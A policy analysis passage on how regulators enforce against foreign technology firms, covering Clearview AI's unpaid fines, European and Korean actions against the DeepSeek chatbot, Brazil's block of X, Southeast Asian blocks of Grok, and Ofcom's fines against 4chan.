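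Governments also have reason to be cautious about arresting foreign managers. If Austria may arrest an American manager over a website's data practices, a government with harsh censorship laws can do the same to the manager of a foreign news site or chatbot. Prosecutors could more easily justify an arrest after a company has defied several regulators, as Clearview has, than as a first response to an unanswered letter.

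### What the unpaid fines have changed

Clearview appears to have stayed out of the European market. It offered British police and government bodies a trial of its service between June 2019 and March 2020, and they ran 721 searches. It had no British or EU clients by the time of the 2022 hearing. But the trial ended two years before the British fine, and the First-tier Tribunal heard no evidence about which side had ended it or why. In 2020 Clearview also decided to cut off all remaining users worldwide who did not work for government agencies or their contractors. So the fines cannot have caused its original departure, though they may have discouraged it from coming back.

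Regulators have more influence over Clearview's customers than over the company itself. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview would violate the GDPR and could lead to penalties. This warning is more credible than the fine against Clearview because a Dutch police force or security company has an address and money in the country, where the authority can enforce a penalty.

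The fines have not removed European faces from Clearview's database. At the time of the British hearing, the company did not try to exclude photographs taken in the United Kingdom, although it could have excluded at least some. In May 2022 it settled a lawsuit that civil liberties groups had brought in Illinois. It then blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in the state, and stopped creating vectors from images on servers with Illinois internet addresses or on websites with words such as "Chicago" in the address. Clearview made these changes for Illinois, where courts could enforce a judgment against it, but made no comparable changes for Britain.

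The Illinois measures would be only a partial remedy in Europe. Clearview estimated in 2022 that only 2% of its images still carried location data, and its software cannot determine where the person in a picture lives. To be sure of removing everyone in Britain, the company might have to delete many images of people whose location it cannot determine. This lends some support to its argument, reported by Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, that an order to delete data could end its business. The argument is odd, though, because Clearview has ignored similar orders elsewhere, and an order could end its business only if the company obeyed it or could be forced to.

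The fines have had some legal value. The Dutch authority used earlier sanctions to show that Clearview was acting deliberately, and the British case led to a detailed ruling on when the law covers a foreign company, although the Court of Appeal may still overturn it. But other companies can see that Clearview has defied regulators for years with few apparent consequences.

The unpaid fines would start to matter if Clearview did business in Europe, because regulators could then try to seize its earnings there. That gives the company a reason to keep its office and income outside Europe, where it can still copy photographs of Europeans.

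## DeepSeek: how one Chinese chatbot answered five regulators

Clearview AI has no European customers to lose, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer founded in 2023, has users in Europe, which should give regulators there more influence over it. In January 2025, the company launched a chatbot app and R1, a model that reportedly matched leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Millions of people around the world downloaded the app within days. The chatbot is free, and anyone can download the models behind it. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees at the time, and it later told Italian officials that it had no offices outside China.

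Within weeks, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), data protection authorities in thirteen EU countries were looking into the chatbot or had received complaints about it. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so no single authority took the lead and each country could act separately. The European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT task force to cover other AI companies, partly to coordinate this work. Few of the inquiries seem to have produced a public result.

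### Italy's ban

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it wrote to DeepSeek's parent company in Hangzhou and its subsidiary in Beijing. It asked what personal data the chatbot collected and why, whether the companies trained their models on data copied from websites, and whether they stored users' data in China.

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in.

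The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR did apply. The same day, it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data. The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists the breaches. DeepSeek had not answered the main questions, had published its privacy policy only in English and had given no clear legal basis for each use of data. It also stored the data in China without the security that the GDPR requires and had no EU representative. The press release announcing the ban, Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes DeepSeek's reply as entirely insufficient.

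The order took effect as soon as DeepSeek received it. Ignoring it is a crime in Italy and can also lead to a GDPR fine. The Garante called the ban "definitive", but it opened a fuller investigation at the same time and reserved the right to take further measures.

The ban works only if DeepSeek turns away users in Italy, because the Garante addressed its order to the company and did not tell internet providers to block the website. DeepSeek appears to have ignored the ban. In September 2025 it told Italy's consumer authority that people in Italy had been able to use its web chat since November 2023, and it cannot run accounts for them without processing their data, which the ban forbids. In December 2025, the authority's officials typed questions into the chatbot in Italian and recorded the answers. DeepSeek did remove its app from Italian app stores, but it did so after the Garante's first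 letter, before the ban.

The ban was still in force in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj, and the Garante does not seem to have lifted it since. The Garante referred to the decision in a July statement on its work in 2025 (Garante Privacy, 2026), and Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy* mentions no later change. There is no sign yet of a fine or a final decision in the investigation.

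DeepSeek soon stopped acting as if EU law did not apply to it. On 14 February 2025 it published a new privacy policy with a section for European users, which set out legal grounds for using their data and stated that its servers were in China.

### South Korea's ten weeks

DeepSeek took a different tone with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), according to Christakis and Raj. The chatbot launched there on 15 January 2025, and at the end of the month the PIPC e-mailed questions to the company, which had no representative in the country. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it removed the app from Korean app stores at the PIPC's request, but existing users could keep using it.

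The PIPC examined the service under the Personal Information Protection Act and found that DeepSeek had been sending data to several companies in China and the United States without asking users or telling them. One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance and had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said this helped with security and with improving the interface, but the PIPC saw no need to send whole prompts. The chatbot's terms barred children under 14, but it had no age check. Users also could not keep their conversations out of the training data.

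DeepSeek fixed many of these problems before the PIPC published its findings. It appointed a Korean representative by late February, added a way to opt out of training on 17 March and supplied a privacy policy in Korean on 28 March. On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. It also introduced an age check and fixed some security weaknesses.

The PIPC published its findings on 24 April, with recommendations that included deleting the data DeepSeek had already sent abroad. DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, which gave them the force of binding orders, and reported on 28 April that it had complied. It put the app back in Korean stores the same day, about ten weeks after removing it. The company had 60 days to submit a compliance report, and the PIPC planned to inspect the service at least twice a year.

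The PIPC can easily check some of these changes from Seoul, such as the Korean privacy policy and the age check. It is much harder to confirm that companies in China have deleted old prompts, or that DeepSeek leaves out the conversations of people who opt out of training. The same problem came up during the inspection. DeepSeek's original privacy policy said that it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can help to identify a person. The company told the PIPC that it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data, which an outsider would struggle to disprove.

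### Greece's order to appoint a representative

Greece's data protection authority asked for much less. It opened an investigation on 6 February 2025, a week after a request from the campaign group Homo Digitalis. On 21 May it ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative under Article 27 of the GDPR. DeepSeek reported on 28 May that it had appointed Prighter, a commercial representation firm, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day.

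Christakis and Raj conclude that the representative rule is a powerful enforcement tool. They suggest that a specific, easily checked order may getregulators faster results than a broad investigation. The Greek case supports this, because other regulators had been complaining about the missing representative since January without result. In early February, for example, Luxembourg's regulator had warned that the lack of a representative made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights.

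But appointing a representative is also one of the easiest demands for a provider to meet. DeepSeek only had to hire Prighter, not change the chatbot. The appointment gave regulators an address in Vienna, but a month later the Berlin regulator was still complaining that DeepSeek had not shown how it protected German users' data in China.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner, Meike Kamp, used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act to report the app as illegal content to the Irish companies that handle the Apple and Google app stores in Europe.

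Article 16 requires companies that host other people's material to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The report, called a notice, must explain where the content is and why it is illegal. The host must review the notice promptly and objectively and tell the sender its decision, but it does not have to agree. Kamp's notice therefore did not oblige Apple or Google to remove anything.

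A notice puts pressure on a host because it can expose the host to liability. Hosts are normally not liable for illegal material that others upload, but they can lose this protection if they know about it and leave it up. A notice counts as giving them that knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal analysis. A host can do this easily enough with a terrorist video, but it is much harder for an app store to judge whether a chatbot breaks the GDPR's rules on sending data to China, which even specialists disagreed about.

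Apple and Google both declined to remove the app, according to Christakis, and it was still in their German stores in January 2026.

Kamp gave her reasons in a press release (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The GDPR applied because DeepSeek described its app in German in the stores and let people use it in German. The service stored all its users' text and uploads on servers in China. The EU has not recognised China's protection of personal data as adequate, so companies need additional safeguards under Article 46 of the GDPR to transfer data there. DeepSeek had not convinced Kamp that it had any. She added that the Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users cannot enforce their rights in China as they could in the EU.

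She turned to the app stores only after DeepSeek had failed to comply, and she coordinated the step with regulators in three other German states. Going to the app stores made practical sense because DeepSeek had apparently ignored the Italian order, whereas Apple and Google have companies and money in the EU.

Christakis thinks that the Berlin regulator chose both the wrong breach and the wrong legal tool. Article 46 is in the GDPR's chapter on transfers. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a transfer takes place when an organisation covered by the GDPR passes personal data to another organisation outside the EU. Someone in Berlin who types a question into DeepSeek gives the data directly to the Chinese company, so no organisation has transferred it. The guidelines include a similar example, in which the transfer rules do not apply.

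DeepSeek would still have to keep the data secure, explain how it uses the data and have a legal basis for doing so. Berlin could have relied on those duties instead, as the Garante did in January when it treated storage in China as a breach of the security rules.

Christakis's objection may not defeat Berlin's whole case. Kamp also accused DeepSeek of passing users' data to Chinese data processors, and that second step could be a transfer even if the first was not. The Korean investigation had found DeepSeek doing something similar with Volcano Engine. But Kamp's press release did not name the processors or treat the two steps separately, which weakened the legal argument.

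In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, Christakis objects to non-binding notices because they push Apple and Google into judging a complicated privacy dispute. An app could also be removed in one EU country and stay available in another. He would have regulators use their GDPR powers first. If a company has no base in the EU and refuses to cooperate, regulators could then send the app stores a formal order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act. The stores would have to obey the order, but a court could review it.

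This would be fairer to everyone involved and more likely to get the app removed. But Berlin would still need a power in German or EU law to issue the order, because Article 9 sets conditions for orders but doesn't authorise anyone to issue them.

### The Italian consumer authority's deal

Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, got further than the Garante with a more modest demand. In April 2025 it opened a case under Italy's Consumer Code, which bans unfair commercial practices, because it suspected that DeepSeek did too little to warn people about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots can produce. The web chat displayed "Generated by AI, for reference only" in English, even to people who wrote in Italian.

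The AGCM first had to notify DeepSeek, so it sent the opening notice on 2 April, but it received no acknowledgement. Its rules allow it to publish a notice in such cases, and it printed this one in its weekly bulletin on 16 June, according to AGCM's *PS12942* (2025), the document in which DeepSeek set out its offer. Publication let the authority continue without waiting for a reply or for help from China.

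DeepSeek first responded on 27 August, when it asked to see the case file. It hired a law firm in Milan, attended a hearing on 16 September and proposed changes, which it revised until November. Italy's communications regulator argued that the matter fell under the Digital Services Act instead, but the AGCM disagreed and continued the case.

In a decision of 16 December 2025, AGCM (2025) accepted the offer and made it binding. DeepSeek promised to:

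- show a permanent warning in Italian below the box where people type, and another on the registration page, telling them to check the chatbot's answers;
- add a separate warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- translate its terms of use into Italian and show them to anyone with an Italian internet address;
- train its staff in Italian consumer law and work on reducing hallucinations.

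The AGCM thought the Italian terms would be the first time DeepSeek had adapted its website for a particular country, although the company had already written a privacy policy for South Korea.

The decision sets two deadlines. DeepSeek promised to make the changes within 90 days of the decision, by mid-March 2026, and had 120 days from receiving the decision to report that it had made them. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* instead mentions a compliance window of 120 days. If DeepSeek breaks its promises, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to its business being suspended for up to 30 days.

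The AGCM announced the outcome on 30 April 2026 in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, along with similar deals with the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. According to the announcement, the permanent warnings were already in place. The AGCM closed all three cases without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

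Anyone can check the warnings by opening the website. The promise to reduce hallucinations is much harder to enforce because DeepSeek did not commit to a measurable target.

The deal also seems inconsistent with the Garante's ban, which the AGCM's decision does not mention. The Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process the data of people in Italy, but the AGCM, also an Italian authority, then approved the wording of a page on which they could register.

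### Why DeepSeek cooperated with some regulators

Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons why DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea and resisted European regulators. The PIPC had a reputation for tough enforcement and had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. South Korean law also made foreign companies more accountable locally. South Korea may also have been a more valuable market to DeepSeek than any single European country.

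That explanation does not easily fit DeepSeek's deal with the AGCM, which the study does not discuss. DeepSeek defied one Italian authority and negotiated with another over the same chatbot, and the value of the Italian market cannot account for the difference.

Fear of punishment does not explain it well either. The Garante's maximum fine is at least double the AGCM's €10 million, and the regulator had acted against chatbots before. It banned ChatGPT in March 2023, then lifted the ban within weeks after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of training. In December 2024, weeks before it wrote to DeepSeek, it fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome has since annulled that fine, according to a June 2026 notice by AI-Regulation. The ruling may damage the Garante's reputation for enforcement, but it came too late to influence DeepSeek's behaviour in 2025. DeepSeek could,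 however, have noticed that Clearview had not paid its Italian fine.

The argument about local accountability is even weaker. The Korean rule Christakis and Raj have in mind, which lawmakers strengthened in April 2025, requires a foreign company with a Korean business unit to name that unit as its representative. DeepSeek had no such unit, and it had appointed a representative and made many of the changes before April. In Italy it dealt with the AGCM through outside lawyers.

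A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek agreed to the demands it could meet without changing how it ran its business. The AGCM mainly wanted a few sentences in Italian and was willing to close the case without finding a breach. Greece wanted a representative. The PIPC's list was much longer and required a proper legal basis for sending data abroad, but it apparently left DeepSeek free to run the service from China. The Garante and Berlin objected to what happened to users' data in China. To satisfy them, DeepSeek might have had to store European data elsewhere, and Christakis found no sign that it had offered to.

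Timing probably also mattered. DeepSeek was a small company suddenly hearing from regulators all over the world when the Garante's questions arrived, and the ban followed two days later. By the time it answered the AGCM, it had had months to find lawyers. But inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek admitted its mistakes to South Korea soon after telling Italy that EU law did not apply.

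It is also unclear how differently DeepSeek now treats its Korean and European users. Christakis and Raj write that Europeans did not clearly get the training opt-out that Koreans received, but Christakis's own article describes a right to opt out in the privacy policy and a setting that turns training off.

### Warnings to users and bans on government devices

Some European regulators warned the public directly. In February 2025 Luxembourg's authority advised people never to enter personal or confidential data into the chatbot, and Poland's recommended "extreme caution". Lithuania's suggested not using it at all, or at least keeping sensitive information out of it. The Dutch authority reminded users that if they uploaded data about other people, that data could end up in China without those people's knowledge. Users might then be responsible for an unlawful disclosure.

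A regulator can issue a warning without the company's cooperation, but the warning protects only people who see it and are willing to use another chatbot.

Governments can do more about their own staff, because they control the devices and can discipline anyone who disobeys. The US Navy told its personnel on 24 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek. Four days later the Pentagon began blocking it on its networks, after some employees had used it for about two days. Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan also restricted it on official devices, as did several South Korean ministries. Companies such as Toyota, Samsung and the Australian telecoms firm Telstra restricted it too.

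These governments worried mainly about espionage and security, so DeepSeek could not expect to get the bans lifted by rewriting its privacy policy. South Korea handled security and privacy separately. Its ministries blocked the chatbot on their own systems, while its privacy regulator worked with the company to get it back into app stores.

The United States went further on Monday, 19 October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive banning DeepSeek throughout the civilian federal government (Kitson, 2026, *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*). *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the ban also covers federal contractors and any technology built with DeepSeek's models. Agencies must remove what they already use and may not buy more.

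An agency can easily find DeepSeek's own app on a phone, but it may not know that a supplier has built a DeepSeek model into another product. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, identifies these embedded models as a major difficulty. The ban does not affect personal use on private computers.

### Whether regulators slowed DeepSeek's growth

Christakis and Raj report that worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models rose 960% in the nine months after the release of R1. They conclude that the regulators' actions had no discernible effect on the company's global growth.

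The figure is weak evidence of whether European regulators reduced use of the chatbot. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and counts downloads of model files from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The European authorities acted against the chatbot, but a developer can run a downloaded model without using DeepSeek's app or sending the company data. The total covers the whole world, so it could have risen steeply even if most Europeans had stopped using DeepSeek. Downloads might also have grown faster without the regulators' actions.

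Estimates of DeepSeek's market share by country are more useful. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that put it at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Use remained low in Europe and North America, which Christakis and Raj think was partly due to investigations, security warnings and government bans.

They may be right, but Europeans also had many other chatbots to choose from. DeepSeek did best where American services were restricted or too expensive, and in some regions it came preinstalled on Huawei phones. Its low share in Europe could therefore be mostly due to competition.

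Comparing Italy and Germany would be a better test, because the app left Italian stores at the end of January 2025 but stayed in German ones. South Korea would also be worth studying, since new downloads stopped there for ten weeks and then resumed.

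## Blocking a service until it complies: X in Brazil and Grok in Southeast Asia

Italy's ban on DeepSeek could work only if the company turned Italian users away. A government can instead have internet providers block a service until the company meets its conditions. Brazil did this in 2024 to X, formerly Twitter. Indonesia and Malaysia did it in January 2026 to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

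### X closes its Brazilian office

The Brazilian dispute began over a few X accounts whose users, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), were harassing a federal police officer and publishing photographs of the officer's family, including a child. The officer had worked on investigations led by Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice. On 7 August 2024 Moraes gave X two hours to block the accounts of nine people, with a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day of delay.

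According to Moraes's *Voto* (2024), the opinion in which he later asked his colleagues to approve the block, Google and Meta obeyed similar orders on time, but X did not. A court official tried to reach X's legal representative in Brazil and learned that he had left. His successor, Rachel Villa Nova, did not answer an e-mail. On 16 August Moraes threatened her with a daily fine, removal from her post and arrest.

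X announced the next day that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff, but Brazilians could still use the service. The threat of arrest had left Moraes with no one at X's Brazilian office to pressure. X also said that its Brazilian team had no control over what the platform blocked. The English judge had seen the same difficulty in the LexisNexis case.

Moraes concluded that X had closed the office so it could keep ignoring the court. Brazil's Civil Code requires foreign companies authorised to operate there to keep a representative who can settle any matter and accept court papers. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one. According to Oxford Analytica, X replied that it would not and that it expected to be suspended. On 30 August Moraes ordered a nationwide block until X obeyed his earlier orders, paid its fines and named a representative.

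### How Brazil carried out the block

Moraes told Anatel, Brazil's telecommunications regulator, to carry out the block, and Anatel passed the order on to internet providers. A provider can block a website by refusing to look up its name, so that the user's browser cannot find the server, or by refusing to carry traffic to the server's numerical address. Brazilian providers used both methods, according to PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X* (2024). DW's *Brazilian judge orders suspension of Elon Musk's X* (2024) reported that by early the next morning, people in Brazil could barely reach X on the web or through its app.

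Moraes also ordered Apple and Google to remove X from their Brazilian app stores, which on its own stops only new downloads. He told them to remove apps for virtual private networks (VPNs) too. VPNs send a user's traffic through a server elsewhere so that the local internet provider cannot see which site the user is visiting. He suspended these orders the same day, to spare other companies the trouble while X still had a chance to comply, but he kept a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X.

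Brazil has about 20,000 internet providers, and Anatel had to notify them all when the block ended, according to Tecknowloggy's *Brazil clears X for return after a monthlong ban* (2024). A service can get around a block by moving to new addresses, which the providers then have to find. Fortune (2024) reported that X briefly came back in mid-September through a technical workaround it called "inadvertent". It went offline again after Moraes threatened further fines.

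The block affected all X users in Brazil, estimated at 20 to 40 million people. Human Rights Watch wrote that they could not take part in worldwide discussions on the platform, including those about the forest fires at the time. Many people moved to the rival networks Threads and Bluesky, but neither attracted an audience close to the size of X's. Journalists and shop owners with large followings on X could not easily bring their followers with them.

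### Charging Starlink for X's fines

Moraes had already tried to collect the fines from Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The money he could freeze at X's own companies did not cover the fines, so on 24 August he made Starlink's two Brazilian companies jointly liable. Starlink had nearly 150,000 subscribers in Brazil that spring. He froze its bank accounts, vehicles, boats and aircraft, as Brazil's Supreme Court recorded in a case brought by the political party Novo (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024).

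Moraes argued that X and Starlink formed a single economic group because Musk controlled both, although they were separate companies with no formal agreement. Brazilian courts already hold companies in a group liable for each other's debts in some labour, tax and civil cases. The Civil Code also lets courts disregard a company's separate legal identity if its owners have abused it. Moraes considered X's decision to close its office to escape court orders such an abuse.

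The main objection is that Starlink was penalized for another company's disobedience. Moraes himself cited a filing showing that Musk held nearly 79% of SpaceX's votes but only about half of its shares, so much of the cost could fall on investors with no say over X. There was good evidence that Musk had closed X's office to avoid the court, but this did not show that he had used Starlink to hide X's money. The court rejected a request from Starlink on 30 August and ordered the release of the accounts on 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Confirmed suspension of X (formerly Twitter) in Brazil*.

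A regulator could use the same method against a foreign AI developer whose owner has another business in the country. But if courts do this often, investors may hesitate to fund a local company that might have to pay a sister company's fines.

### X gives in

By 21 September X had blocked the accounts and named a representative, according to Brasil de Fato. It chose Villa Nova, the lawyer Moraes had threatened with arrest, ABCD Jornal reported.

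The court still wanted X to pay its fines. JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024) put them at R$18.3 million in late September, but the total had grown by the time X paid, partly because of a new daily fine after the service briefly returned. On 4 October X paid R$28.6 million (about $5.2 million), but into the wrong bank account, which delayed its return by a few days. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

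X had now met all three conditions. When it returned, it promised to keep defending free speech "within the boundaries of the law", according to DW.

### Free expression and proportionality

According to the Inter-American Law Review, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights considers blocking an entire platform an extreme measure that must meet strict legal requirements. Critics of the Brazilian block thought it failed this kind of test because it silenced millions of people over a few accounts. The Reason Foundation's *How Brazil’s X ban signals growing control over online free speech* similarly complained that earlier Brazilian bans had shut down whole platforms over one blogger's profile.

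The government's lawyers answered that the block was meant to make X obey court orders and was not aimed at users' opinions, Expresso Carioca's *AGU defende manutenção da suspensão da rede social X no Brasil* reported. But Moraes also justified the block by arguing that X would spread disinformation and hate speech before October's municipal elections, and that freedom of expression does not protect illegal acts. His concern about what people might post makes it harder to present the block as purely a way to enforce orders.

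Moraes could better defend the block as proportionate because he had tried milder measures first. He had fined X, threatened its representative, frozen money and set a deadline, and X had still not obeyed. X could also have ended the block at any time by meeting his conditions. Human Rights Watch criticised the block's effect on users but acknowledged that the company had repeatedly failed to obey the court's decisions or even appeal against them.

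The fine for using a VPN is harder to justify. Brazil's bar association objected that the court was penalising people who were not parties to the case, and that nobody should be fined without a chance to defend themselves. The digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, in *Nota pública sobre decisão do STF sobre VPNs* (2024), added that journalists need VPNs to protect their communications. The fine applied only to people who used a VPN to reach X, but a journalist might have had good reason to do so.

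A panel of five justices, including Moraes, upheld the block and the VPN fine on 2 September. One of them, Luiz Fux, said the decision should not reach people and companies outside the case, except those who used X for illegal acts, according to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Federal Court upholds nationwide suspension of X* (2024). His colleague Flávio Dino replied to critics that the courts allow parties to appeal orders but not to obstruct them. That was a fair criticism of X, but it did not answer the objection about users, whom the court had never given a hearing. Conservative groups also complained that Moraes had not taken the case to the full court of eleven justices.

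### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Grok is free to use on X, where people can ask it to create images or alter photographs. Its Grok Imagine feature had a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). By early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent.

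Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It demanded "effective technical and moderation safeguards" to prevent images that would break Malaysian law, according to TechNode Global (2026). Newswav's *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026) reported that X's replies of 7 and 9 January mainly described how users could report such images. The regulator wanted X to stop Grok from making the images, but users can report an image only once it exists. The regulator restricted access to Grok on 11 January and hired lawyers to start legal proceedings.

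Representatives of X met the regulator on 21 January, and Malaysia restored access two days later. X had confirmed that the safeguards were in place, according to Bernama (2026), and the regulator said it would keep monitoring the service.

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, a day before Malaysia. Its communications ministry had found that Grok lacked adequate rules against making pornographic images from real photographs, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. The ministry also warned that the ban could become permanent.

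X wrote to the minister listing steps it had taken to prevent misuse, and promised to obey Indonesian law. The ministry restored access on 1 February, about three weeks after the block. In ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry planned to test the new measures and could cut off access again.

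Both governments therefore relied largely on the company's assurances when they restored Grok. Neither seems to have published test results showing that Grok now refused to make the images. It is also unclear how completely the blocks worked. Internet providers can block Grok's website, but they cannot easily block Grok within X, because the traffic is encrypted and they mostly see only that someone is connecting to X.

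X had other reasons to change Grok besides the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks. The Philippines blocked it too, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and the European Commission followed with its own on 26 January. X might have added much the same safeguards without those blocks, though perhaps not as quickly.

### When blocking works

Brazil was X's third-largest market. Matteo Ceurvels of the research firm Emarketer told NPR (2024) that X probably gave in because it was losing millions of users and the advertising revenue they brought in. Telegram had earlier complied with Moraes's orders within hours of a suspension order, according to Lawfare. X also faced pressure from fines and the freezing of Starlink's accounts, so it is hard to know how much the block contributed to its compliance.

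The same threat would do little against a company like Clearview AI. A small country may also have less influence than Brazil, since a company could decide that leaving would cost less than changing its product. The government would then have to keep the block or back down. Keeping it is harder if local businesses and public services rely on the product, as they increasingly do on AI models.

Brazil could also easily check whether X had met its conditions. The court could open the blocked accounts' pages, contact the new representative and check that the payment had reached its bank account. Malaysia and Indonesia had a harder time checking compliance, because Grok may refuse one request for a sexualised image but accept another worded differently. Officials can try many requests, but xAI can change the model afterwards, so they would have to keep testing.

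Using a block to obtain an AI developer's internal safety test results would be harder still. The company might hand over some documents to get its service unblocked, but the regulator could not easily tell whether the worst results were missing.

### Brazil's new rules on local representatives

Brazil has tightened its rules on legal representatives since the dispute with X. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that foreign internet companies operating in Brazil must keep a legal representative there so that courts can enforce orders against them. The court settled the ruling's final terms on 17 June 2026, according to Itabira Online.

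The wording appears in Justice Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*. Companies must have an office and a representative in Brazil and publish the contact details on their websites. The representative must be a company based in Brazil, whereas Moraes had been willing to accept an individual from X. It must have full powers to answer regulators and courts, explain how the service moderates content and manages risks, carry out court orders, and pay fines.

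This goes much further than the GDPR, because a Brazilian court could collect the foreign company's fine from its representative. But the text, like the GDPR, doesn't require the representative to hold a minimum amount of capital, so there may be little to seize. The ruling mainly concerns content that users post, but its term "internet application providers" is probably broad enough to include chatbot websites.

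A separate law on protecting children online, the ECA Digital, took effect in March 2026. It covers digital products aimed at children or likely to attract them, wherever the provider is, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (2025). Its definition of a digital product includes software and internet applications, so a popular chatbot could easily qualify. Providers must manage risks to children's safety and health, and take reasonable steps to keep children away from content that encourages self-harm.

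This law also requires foreign providers to have a representative. Demarest's *Cartilha ECA Digital* (2026), a guide from a Brazilian law firm, explains that the representative must have authority to accept summonses and official notices in court and regulatory cases. A court official would then not have to search for someone to take the papers, as one did with X. But if a foreign company refuses to appoint anyone, Brazil may again have to block its service.

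## Ofcom and 4chan: a British regulator and an American website

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, can also make internet providers block a foreign website, but only with a court's approval. Against 4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously, it has so far relied on letters and fines. The site's lawyer has answered some of Ofcom's demands with AI-generated pictures of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

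### Which foreign services the Act covers

As Parliament passed it in 2023, the Act covers search engines, services where users share material with each other, and sites that publish pornography. A foreign service has to comply if it has "links with the United Kingdom". According to Burges Salmon, a service has such links if it has a significant number of British users, if it treats Britain as a target market, or if its use in Britain creates a material risk of significant harm to people there. A site with very few British users could still meet the last test.

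Ofcom relied on the figures 4chan gave advertisers. The site claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7% of them British (about 1.4 million people), its largest share after the United States. Katten notes that the decision gave other companies a first indication of what Ofcom considers a significant number, though it does not show how far below 7% a site would have to be to fall outside the Act.

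The duties are narrower than the tests suggest. They extend only to the design, operation and use of a service in the United Kingdom, according to a provisional decision Ofcom sent to 4chan (Ofcom, 2025). 4chan could therefore comply by showing age checks to visitors in the UK and leaving the site unchanged for everyone else.

### From information notice to court order

Ofcom usually starts with an information notice, which can request anything it needs for its online safety work. Ignoring the notice is a criminal offence. If Ofcom suspects a breach, it sends the company a provisional decision and gives it time to respond. The final decision can include a fine, a list of things the company must do, and a further penalty for each day it fails to do them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

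In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for what the Act calls business disruption measures (Ofcom, *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*, 2025). The court can order payment and advertising companies to stop serving the site, or order internet providers to block it in Britain. These orders bind intermediaries, so Ofcom does not need the foreign company's cooperation to carry them out.

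### The fines against 4chan

The Act required services to assess by 16 March 2025 how likely their users were to come across illegal material. On 14 April Ofcom sent 4chan a notice asking for a copy of its assessment. 4chan did not reply, and Ofcom opened an investigation in June. Ofcom also sent a second notice asking about the company's worldwide revenue, which 4chan did not answer either. When Ofcom issued a provisional decision in August, 4chan responded only to object that the demands violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, and that Ofcom had not delivered them properly.

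Ofcom fined the company in October 2025 for ignoring the two notices and again in March 2026 for breaching the safety duties themselves.

| Date of decision | Breach | Fine | Further penalty for each day of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Failing to answer two information notices | £20,000 | £100, for up to 60 days |
| 19 March 2026 | No effective age checks to keep children away from pornography | £450,000 | £500, until 1 June 2026 at the latest |
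| 19 March 2026 | No adequate assessment of the risk of illegal content | £50,000 | £200, until 1 June 2026 at the latest |
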